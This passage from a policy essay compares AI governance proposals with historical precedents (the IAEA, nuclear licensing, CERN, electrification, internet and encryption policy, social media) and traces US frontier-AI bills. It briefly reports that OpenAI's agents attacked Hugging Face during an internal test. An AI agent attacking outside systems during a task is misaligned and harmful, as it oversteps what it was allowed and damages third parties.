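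The hardest objection to answer is that governments do not agree on the danger. Afina and Lewis wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. The case for such a risk is stronger now than it was in 2023, partly because of the July attack on Hugging Face, but no AI disaster has yet shown the danger as clearly as Hiroshima showed the danger of nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues, who think the risk is extreme, concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that a serious scare could create that will quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did. If so, engineers should develop the inspection methods before that happens.

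Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that a nuclear-style system may suit AI if it poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and has physical assets that officials can monitor. Frontier training currently requires substantial resources and uses physical assets that officials can monitor. But governments still dispute whether AI poses such serious risks, and cheaper training could eventually remove the resource barrier.

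Non-nuclear states accepted IAEA safeguards, including inspections, partly because they wanted reactors and medical isotopes. The "Chips for Peace" plan, which Hatz describes, would copy that bargain. Members would regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits widely, while restricting the supply of chips to countries that stayed out. Leaders who cite the IAEA usually mention the inspectors but say little about sharing the benefits.

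AI leaders may also want a less international body than the IAEA's name suggests. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulation that included independent testing and an organisation led by the United States. Backovsky and Bryson, who defend the IAEA as a model, also want American leadership, but they attribute the agency's success to a secretariat independent enough to contradict the US government, as it did over Iraq. China would probably see an American-led inspectorate much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

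For two rivals, a better model than the IAEA might be the several nuclear arms treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) inspected each other directly. They exchanged lists of missiles, allowed a fixed number of visits a year and used satellites to look for anything missing from the lists. At a few missile factories, each side had about 30 monitors living near the gates to check what came out. Advanced chips also come from a small number of factories, so monitors at the gates could count them before anyone could hide them.

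### Licensing at home

National regulators, not the IAEA, decide whether a reactor is safe enough to run. In the United States, that regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created in 1974 by splitting up an older agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

The commission works by licensing. A company traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and a second to operate it, but since 1989 it has been able to apply for both together. The company bears the burden of proving that its design is safe. Government inspectors work at each plant permanently, and the commission can fine an operator or order it to shut down. Unlike the IAEA, it acts with the force of national law.

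The AI equivalents of the two permits would be permission to train a model and permission to release it. Requiring permission to train would address Amodei's worry about harm before release. The former OpenAI safety lead who wants rules like those for nuclear plants is asking for something similar.

The main technical problem is working out the risk. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve will fail and combine the figures into a probability of an accident. Developers have no comparable method for a large AI model, which may fail in ways nobody has thought of. A regulator that demanded such a probability would either refuse every application or accept nearly meaningless figures.

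Licensing could also slow the industry more than its supporters intend. Very few American reactors both started and finished construction in the four decades after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Some people blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and others blame cheap gas and badly managed construction. Delay would hurt an AI company more, because a model can be out of date within months. People who think AI development is moving too fast would see the delay as an advantage.

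### How CERN works

European scientists and governments founded CERN to rebuild physics after the war and to stop researchers from leaving for the United States. Twelve states signed its convention in 1953, and the organisation came into being the next year. The convention limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". It also says CERN shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available.

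CERN's members pay in proportion to their national income, averaged over recent years, and no state pays more than 25 per cent of the budget. Each has one vote in the governing council regardless of what it pays. Germany contributes about a fifth of the budget, and small countries pay very little for access to the same machines.

In 2012, CERN had 20 member states, more than 10,000 researchers on site and a budget of over a billion Swiss francs, according to *Enhancing Invenio Digital Library With An External Relevance Ranking Engine* (2012), a paper about its document system. Several more states have joined since. Most of the effort goes into the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring in which physicists smash particles together, and there would be little point in every country having one.

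The CERN model suits particle physics unusually well because physicists broadly agree on which machine they need next, the results have no immediate commercial or military value, and publishing them harms nobody. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ mainly in how many of these conditions they do without.

### Three proposals with the same name

The most modest proposal is a shared computing centre for scientists. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, an early supporter, wanted an international collaboration on CERN's scale that would fund ambitious basic research, bring many disciplines together and share the results globally, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021). In the simplest version that Sastry and colleagues describe, the organisation would only provide computing for any large AI research project.

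This is the closest of the three to CERN, since it could publish everything and do no military work. But physicists have to share a collider because it works only as a whole, whereas anyone can divide up a computing centre or rent one from a cloud company. A shared centre would help academics who cannot pay commercial prices, but governments could help them in much the same way with grants to buy computing time.

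CERN has its own AI project, which people could easily confuse with these proposals. In October 2026, it signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral to train a model for physicists on billions of simulated collisions, according to *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* (Constantin, 2026).

The second proposal is a public laboratory that would build its own AI models and make them trustworthy. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has developed the most detailed version. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues argue that the European Union regulates AI well but has failed to produce companies that can compete with the American leaders. They put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years and give this breakdown of a central estimate.

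| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia "superchips", with two AI chips in each | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between the chips | €5 billion |
| 3,000 staff at an average cost of €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |
| Total | €31.5 billion |

The International Center for Future Generations' *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* points out that this is about a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme. It comes to €10.5 billion a year, roughly nine times CERN's budget. If members paid in proportion to national income, Germany would contribute around €2.5 billion a year, compared with about 250 million Swiss francs for CERN.

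Even so, the laboratory's three-year budget is no longer enough to meet its original goal. Juijn and colleagues chose 200,000 superchips so that the laboratory could compete with the leading companies by 2026. But the whole plan needs 470 megawatts, less than half of a one-gigawatt campus, and Amazon alone expects to spend several times the laboratory's budget this year. The better argument for the laboratory is that it would back between three and ten research programmes that the leading companies neglect, such as systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour and methods for seeing what happens inside a model. Some of that work needs much less compute than the largest commercial models, though Juijn and colleagues think any approach that succeeds will eventually need a great deal.

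The laboratory would differ from CERN. The International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* takes the laboratory's research structure from ARPA, the American defence agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would have great freedom to hand out money, and the organisation would expect most of its projects to fail. Companies would help fund it, and it would also earn income by licensing technology and renting out computing capacity. It could not publish everything, because in-house teams would handle sensitive projects under tight security. CERN's exclusion of military work would also be hard to keep, because Juijn and colleagues include defence against cyberwarfare among the laboratory's benefits. The main similarity to CERN is that European governments would pool their money under public control.

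Those changes may be sensible. A laboratory that published every method for finding weaknesses in computer systems would help attackers, and one that ignored industry would do little for Europe's economy. But the changes also make CERN's long record of success weaker evidence that the plan would work, since openness and distance from commerce have helped CERN keep its members together.

Under the third proposal, one international project would develop the most advanced AI. Sastry and colleagues see it as an alternative to large corporate or national projects and think one organisation might be easier to keep safe and secure than many. It could also remove the commercial race that Amodei and others blame for haste. OpenAI's leaders suggested a joint project of this kind in 2023.

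Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, consider a milder form, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop advanced systems and spread their benefits. They are unsure it could work, because it would have to both build technology powerful enough to matter and stop dangerous versions from spreading. They also describe a project devoted only to safety research, with access to leading developers' models. That project is closer to CERN, since sharing safety methods is usually less risky for countries than sharing the most capable models.

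A single project to build the most advanced AI would have to abandon most of CERN's rules. It could not publish its best work, and its product would have obvious military value even if its charter ruled out military work. Equal votes for every member would be hard to defend if the United States supplied most of the chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues would object to anyone building such an AI for now, because they think no international body knows how to make it safe either.

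A CERN for AI would also need a monopoly, which CERN has never had. American physicists ran rival accelerators throughout the Cold War, and this did no harm. But if companies or governments could go on training frontier models outside the joint project, the race would continue with one more competitor. Members would have to ban that work everywhere else and send inspectors to enforce the ban, which is close to what Baruch proposed for atomic energy in 1946. They would also have to decide whether to admit China, which would have a reason to build a competing project if it were left out. Letting it in would mean sharing American companies' most valuable secrets with the country that the United States has tried hardest to keep from getting advanced chips.

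## Electricity and the internet as models for AI

In most plans based on the Manhattan Project, the IAEA or CERN, governments either build AI or inspect it. People who compare AI with electricity or the internet usually expect companies to build it and everyone else to find uses for it. But the internet began as a government project, and American governments regulated electricity closely during the decades it took to transform factories. These comparisons also make AI sound much less alarming than a bomb, because almost everybody now relies on electricity and the internet.

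### Why factories gained so late

The economist Paul David made electrification the standard example of a slow technological revolution. In 1990, when companies had spent heavily on computers with little visible gain in productivity, he pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electricity. Thomas Edison had opened his first power stations in 1882, but by David's figures, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light.

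In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. The shafts turned whenever the engine ran, even if most machines were idle. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep machines close to the engine, and braced the buildings to hold the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories moved, in roughly three steps, from this system to electric motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930.

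1. The owner replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts.
2. Under "group drive", several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of related machines.
3. Under "unit drive", each machine had its own motor.

The largest gains came with unit drive, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work. They could also use light, single-storey buildings, move materials through without back-tracking, and alter one department without shutting down the whole plant. But a factory designed for steam was rarely worth scrapping while it still worked, so many owners added motors to the equipment they had. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, think the main reason for the delay was that working factories were rarely worth replacing.

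Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. For about three decades before that, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 per cent a year. In the 1920s it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Across the whole private economy, the same measure rose by only 22 per cent over the decade, or about 2 per cent a year, because farms and many other businesses improved much less than factories.

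Steam was also slow to raise productivity. An IMF article (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains came only after 1830, when steam-powered industries had become a large enough part of the economy.

If AI follows this pattern, the gains will be small for years, then large and widespread once organisations have redesigned their work. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is at the first of the three steps.

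The forty-year delay is a poor forecast for AI, however. David and Wright attribute the boom of the 1920s to electricity and several other causes: the end of mass immigration from Europe, real hourly wages in industry that were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier, and heavy investment in new plants. AI also reaches its users over existing networks, so companies don't have to wait for old buildings to wear out before adopting it. And unlike an electric motor, a capable AI agent might take over a task using the same software and instructions as the person who did it before, with little reorganisation.

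### The rules that came with electricity

Ng's electric motor needed no licence, but the company that supplied its power eventually had to answer to several kinds of regulator.

Safety rules for electricity came early. In October 1889, a lineman named John Feeks died on the wires above a Manhattan street in front of a lunchtime crowd, and the city soon began cutting down dangerous overhead lines. Fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894. In 1897, insurers, engineers and manufacturers agreed on a National Electrical Code, which cities and states later wrote into law.

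Price regulation began with a request from the industry. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, proposed in 1898 that states should give each supplier an exclusive territory and control its prices. He was trying to avoid both competition and the growing movement for city-owned power. Wisconsin and New York gave commissions this job in 1907, and most other states followed. The commissions generally used a formula like this one:

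allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

Suppose a company has invested $100 million and its costs, depreciation and taxes come to $20 million a year. If the commission allows a 7 per cent return on the investment, the company may collect $27 million a year. If it sells 900 million kilowatt-hours, the average price is 3 cents. The company must also serve everyone in its territory who will pay that price. The company can raise its profits by building more than its customers need, which is a known flaw of this system.

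The federal government acted when state commissions could not cope. General Electric secretly controlled light-bulb companies that it ran as though they were rivals, until an antitrust case forced it to stop in 1911. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned power industry, often through several layers of subsidiaries in different states. Insull's group collapsed that year and ruined many small investors. In 1935, Congress passed a law to break up the most sprawling of these groups.

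In the early 1930s, only about a tenth of American farms had electricity, because private companies found it unprofitable to run long lines to scattered customers. President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935, which lent money to farmers' cooperatives to build their own lines. By the early 1950s, around nine in ten farms were connected.

Each part of this history suggests a different policy for AI:

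| Part of the precedent | Implied remedy for AI |
|---|---|
| Motors and appliances | Rules for particular uses and none for the underlying models |
| Electrical codes and testing laboratories | Compulsory technical standards and outside tests |
| State utility commissions | Controlled prices and a duty to serve every customer |
| The break-up of holding companies | Limits on owning chips, data centres and models together |
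| Rural electrification | Public loans for people and places that the market neglects |

Price control looks like the weakest of these for now. States allowed electricity monopolies because a second set of wires down every street would have been wasteful. AI customers can easily switch among several developers, which compete on quality as well as price. The case for it would be stronger if one company came to control most of the compute. Universal access also means something different for AI. Anyone with an internet connection can already reach a chatbot, but computing power, skills and models that work well in less common languages are scarce.

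The electrical code is a better analogy for AI, and it resembles the testing that Amodei and Altman want. But insurers understood how a bad wire starts a fire, while developers often cannot explain why a model misbehaves. AI models may also pursue goals, unlike electric current.

Insull's story helps in judging company leaders who ask for regulation. He wanted protection from rivals and got it, and his customers probably gained as well. According to David and Wright, factory electrification gained real momentum after 1914–1917, when the prices of state-regulated utilities, adjusted for inflation, fell substantially. They attribute the fall to larger power plants, wider networks, and political changes that freed utilities from control by individual towns. Wartime inflation must account for part of it, because a price that a commission holds steady falls in real terms as other prices rise.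 Still, American factories electrified fastest under state price regulation, which is evidence against the view that regulation must slow a technology's spread. The same political changes helped capital flow into the holding companies that Congress later broke up.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this kind of history to build a general theory of AI's effects in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" to mean that it is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its largest effects on the economy and society will take decades. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they call electricity and the internet normal too.

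They expect AI to pass through several stages, each with its own obstacles. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slide presentation based on the essay, gives an example of each stage and a way to measure it.

| Stage | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Development of products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users |
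| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation by organisations and society | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics |

A high score at the first stage may not predict results at the last. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work differs from answering exam questions. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. A decade later, employment and wages for radiologists were still rising, according to the journalist Derek Thompson.

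Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks that nobody predicted. They also want to help AI spread by funding training, open data and energy supply. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, which people who compare AI with nuclear weapons often suggest. They think this would concentrate power and make the shock more sudden when others got the technology anyway.

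Kapoor and Narayanan updated their argument in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They put more weight than before on removing obstacles. For instance, if clinical trials would delay medicines that AI discovers, they want to know how to make trials faster without making them unsafe.

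They also criticise the many AI chief executives who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles. A chief executive can use the electricity analogy to argue that everyone will need AI, but the history of electricity also suggests that investors might wait a long time for their returns.

### AI use in 2026

Surveys show AI spreading quickly among American businesses but not yet having much effect. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent had used it to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 per cent had, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, so later figures are not comparable. That wider share rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's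 *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Use is much higher among large firms, at 40.7 per cent for those with at least 250 employees, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product in September 2026. That figure seems to come from customers of Ramp, which issues business payment cards, and these customers may well be keener on new software than the average firm.

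The Census figures allow a rough comparison with electric motors:

- 24.6 − 17.3 = 7.3 percentage points in about 10.6 months
- 50 − 24.6 = 25.4 points still to go
- 25.4 ÷ 7.3 × 10.6 ≈ 37 months

At that pace, half of American businesses would be using AI by late 2029, about six years after the first Census count. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from under 5 per cent of factory power to just over half.

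But a business counts as an AI user if one employee has used it once in a fortnight, whereas David's figures measure how much of the work electricity did. A fairer comparison would use working time. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. That is under 4 per cent of a 40-hour week, close to the motors' share of factory power in 1899. According to Narayanan's slides, Americans use generative AI for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all their working hours. If it saves about a quarter of that time, labour productivity rises by less than 1 per cent.

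*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) similarly argues that "deployment is not diffusion". A developer can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most of them may ignore it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on a given day.

Businesses also report small effects. In a survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. In the Census supplement that ended in February 2026, 2.3 per cent of businesses said AI had increased their employment, 2.0 per cent said it had reduced it, and 95.7 per cent reported no change.

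These results fit the slow-diffusion view, but they come from early in a year in which AI systems became much more capable. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check, but they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. This is decent evidence about research in 2026, but it gives less reason to expect delay in programming or mathematics, where a computer can check much of the work.

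The theory is less convincing about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that "benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test that involved no customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that the remedy was better defences at Hugging Face. Even so, a serious accident may require only one organisation, not the millions that must change how they work to produce a productivity boom.

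AI companies also face fewer obstacles to using AI than almost anyone else. They write their own software, employ people who know the models well and don't need customers' permission to automate their research. The history of factory electrification is therefore least reassuring when applied to AI companies, where Amodei's main worry, AI that speeds up its own development, would arise.

### The American internet settlement of the 1990s

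People who want light regulation of AI often prefer the internet as a precedent, because it spread much faster than electricity and the US government deliberately left much of it to companies.

The Defense Department's research agency paid for the early work on the internet, and in the 1980s the National Science Foundation ran NSFNET, which linked many other networks. The foundation told its regional networks to find commercial customers and encouraged companies to build their own long-distance networks. It stopped funding NSFNET in 1995 and left the business to those companies. Vermeer thinks this might be a best case for a partnership led by the private sector, with the government as funder and early customer.

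In 1995, a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all. Congress removed that incentive with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The section bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else has posted, and it protects services that remove material in good faith. Its exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

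In July 1997, President Clinton's administration said in its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce that the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions. Where rules were necessary, they should be "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple". The framework was a nonbinding policy statement, but it guided American officials at home and negotiators abroad.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out online commerce. Congress kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. The act did not exempt online shopping from ordinary sales tax, although people often remember it that way.

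Applied to AI, this settlement means that companies lead, governments make few rules until they see a definite problem, and states do not divide the national market. The last of these was the most useful to supporters of the 2025 attempt to bar state AI laws.

The precedent does not support that attempt very well. Congress stopped states from taxing the internet in certain ways and from making online services liable for other people's posts, but states remained free to pass other internet laws. California's 2002 data breach notification law became a model for the rest of the country. Congress itself passed rules on children's privacy and online copyright in 1998. Federal rules also required the big telephone companies to let other firms offer data services over their lines, so early internet providers did not need to build a network to every home.

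Section 230 may also be less useful to AI companies than the comparison implies. It protects a service from liability for information that someone else provides, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers. Two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it does not cover generative AI. A developer who wanted the same protection would probably need Congress to pass a new law.

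### What light regulation achieved

The main evidence for the 1990s approach is that American companies came to dominate search, online shopping and social media in most of the world, and that Section 230 protected small websites from lawsuits that could easily have closed them.

It is harder to show that light regulation was the cause. The United States also had more venture capital than Europe, a very large market with one main language, and decades of public spending on computer science. In 2000 the European Union gave companies that host other people's material similar, though more conditional, protection from liability, but no company comparable to Google emerged there. In China, several giant internet companies grew under strict censorship, helped by the exclusion of foreign rivals.

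Encryption is a better comparison, because it involved the same government and largely the same industry in the same years. While Clinton's officials were telling other countries to leave online commerce alone, they were restricting exports of the software that kept it secure. Vermeer calls this history a cautionary tale.

Encryption was almost entirely a government matter until the 1970s, when academics invented a method that suited commercial use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding such research. It then warned an engineers' association that a conference on the subject would break arms-export rules. After protests and congressional hearings, the agency began talking to universities, and they agreed on a limited security review.

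That agreement did not last. Banks, shops and hospitals needed encryption as they moved online, but the government still classified strong encryption as a munition. American companies could export it only under conditions such as keeping a spare key for the authorities. A 1996 National Academies report concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and the government dropped most of the export controls within a few years.

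The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway. There is some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign ones. Some technical standards kept a weak "export-grade" option, which attackers could exploit long after the policy had ended. Many engineers also stopped trusting the NSA.

The encryption precedent applies best to AI models that anyone can download, since their weights spread as easily as encryption software did. It applies less well to closed frontier models, because building one takes a data centre full of chips, whereas a programmer could write an encryption program from a published paper. Strong encryption is also mainly a defensive tool, so spreading it made most people safer, but AI helps attackers as well as defenders. Vermeer advises caution about the encryption approach and thinks the internet's model may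 suit AI that poses minimal risks, which leaves open how many AI systems pose only minimal risks.

### Social media and the cost of waiting

Many legislators now draw the opposite lesson from the same history, that Congress waited too long to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal made this argument at the May 2023 hearing where Altman called for an agency like the IAEA.

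There is plenty of evidence that social media has caused harm. In 2018, UN investigators said that it had helped to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, where the army had killed thousands of them, and Facebook admitted that it had not done enough. The same year, the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The evidence on teenagers' mental health is more mixed, since surveys tend to find only weak links between mental health and time spent online. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin had a better test, because Facebook reached American colleges at different times, starting in 2004, and they could compare them. They found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived.

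Waiting to regulate a technology that later caused harm was a mistake only if an earlier rule would have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost and legislators could have known what to write. When Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, the social media it could have regulated were message boards. Facebook did not exist yet, and it introduced its news feed only in 2006.

Vermeer describes this problem as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, changing it is easy, but nobody knows which changes will matter. By the time the harms are clear, change is expensive. His example is the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A different design at the start might have made censorship harder for authoritarian governments, but replacing the system now would be extremely difficult.

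The 1998 children's privacy law is one case where Congress did act early, but the law did not help much because it was so easy to avoid. Websites generally had to get a parent's permission before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Many social networks responded by banning younger children, who then lied about their age. The law applied to general websites only when they actually knew that a user was a child, so companies had a reason not to find out.

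Governments can also regulate a technology long after it has spread. Australia began barring children under 16 from holding social media accounts in December 2025, about two decades after the first big networks appeared, and by then a generation had grown up without that restriction.

The argument for waiting therefore depends on whether people can repair the damage afterwards. A government can correct a badly designed chatbot for schoolchildren once the problems appear, much as Australia is trying to do with social media. It could not do the same if dangerous model weights were in circulation. Legislators who regret waiting on social media still have to choose a remedy for AI. They could make developers liable for harm, require licences, set age limits or order companies to report incidents, but the history of social media is little help in deciding which.

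## Whether Washington took up the comparisons

At the May 2023 Senate hearing where Richard Blumenthal warned against waiting as Congress had with social media, Altman asked senators to license and test AI models above a certain level of capability. Officials in Washington have since also considered a crash project, a bar on state AI laws and a deliberate slowdown. All four ideas are documented in dated hearings, bills, orders and votes, so the five tests of influence can be applied to them.

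### Licensing

Josh Hawley, the senior Republican at the hearing, asked in his opening remarks whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Altman had not yet spoken, so the comparison did not come from his testimony. Altman then proposed domestic licensing and an international agency like the IAEA. Another senator, Lindsey Graham, offered a precedent for the domestic licence, pointing out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman, wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines.

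In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for an AI law. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for risky uses, such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. People could sue AI companies for harm, and Section 230 would not protect the companies.

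Altman's request passes three of the tests. It came four months before the framework, the framework's remedy is close to what he asked for, and he had asked the two senators in person. The wording is weaker evidence of his influence, because the framework proposed licensing without any historical comparison. The senators could also have got the idea elsewhere. Marcus had asked for something similar at the same hearing, Representative Ted Lieu had called for a dedicated AI agency that January, and the lawyer Andrew Tutt had proposed "an FDA for algorithms" in 2017. Altman probably made licensing easier to propose, since senators could say that the industry's best-known executive accepted it. But his IAEA comparison can't have contributed much to the proposal for a domestic licence, because the IAEA doesn't issue licences.

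Altman later turned against the idea, telling the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be disastrous for American leadership. Four months later, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Hawley was still calling for mandatory tests in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The senators' persistence after Altman changed his mind suggests they were not only following him.

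*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
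| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main rule | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | Government safety standards, plus possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced | Discussion draft |

Only MONITOR would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, federal officials already have some control over releases without a licensing law.

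The FRONTIER Act grew out of state law more than out of any leader's analogy. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a broader draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It would have made developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue publish their safety frameworks, according to ArcaMax. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with two earlier state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Several differences are in the definitions. For example, the state laws count deaths and damage as a catastrophe only if they come from a single incident, a condition the federal draft leaves out.

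Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the part on frontier AI as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, supported the bill and said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that his group wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers". Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors only in September, so that comparison cannot have produced the original bill.

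Schiff's case is more promising. Amodei called for slower development on Saturday 12 September. The next day, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, urged colleagues to heed the warnings of experts and executives. He said one of the most promising suggestions was to put "truly independent monitors within the AI companies", and that Congress should require this of all of them. The date, the remedy and much of the wording fit Amodei's essay. But Schiff did not borrow Amodei's precedent. He cited social media and foreign interference online, both of which he considers failures by Congress. His MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, also relies on outside verification organisations, so it departs from the suggestion he had praised.

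The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's requests, although Schiff did not sponsor it. It would put evaluators inside companies and let the regulator hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Amodei had asked for inside evaluators and a slower pace in September, before the sponsors announced an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This combination is unusual enough to be evidence that the sponsors drew on his requests.

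Still, AI company employees had asked for pacing in July, and in 2023 OpenAI's leaders had suggested a yearly limit on improvement. SAFE also goes further than Amodei's arrangement, since its evaluators would work for the government and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders. Government evaluators are more like bank supervisors than the nonprofit staff Anthropic let in are. The drafters may have taken the banking precedent more seriously than Amodei did, or they may not have trusted evaluators whom a company can ask to leave.

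Congress has enacted none of the three. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The only enacted law listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes.

### A Manhattan Project in name

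Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay Situational Awareness in June 2024, soon after losing his job as a researcher at OpenAI. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and he predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to join a national project and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. His former employer's name helped him get readers. Ivanka Trump recommended the essay to her followers that September.

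The comparison was already popular among people close to Donald Trump. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that his allies had drafted an executive order for a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its first recommendation that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Gibbons).

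The commission's proposal would have let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and given their supplies the highest priority under defence procurement rules. Those companies would have kept their laboratories and staff. Aschenbrenner expected something much more like Groves's project, with researchers behind guarded gates. Both wanted to reach AGI before China, but this shared goal isn't strong evidence that he influenced the commission, since many people in Washington wanted the same thing in 2024.

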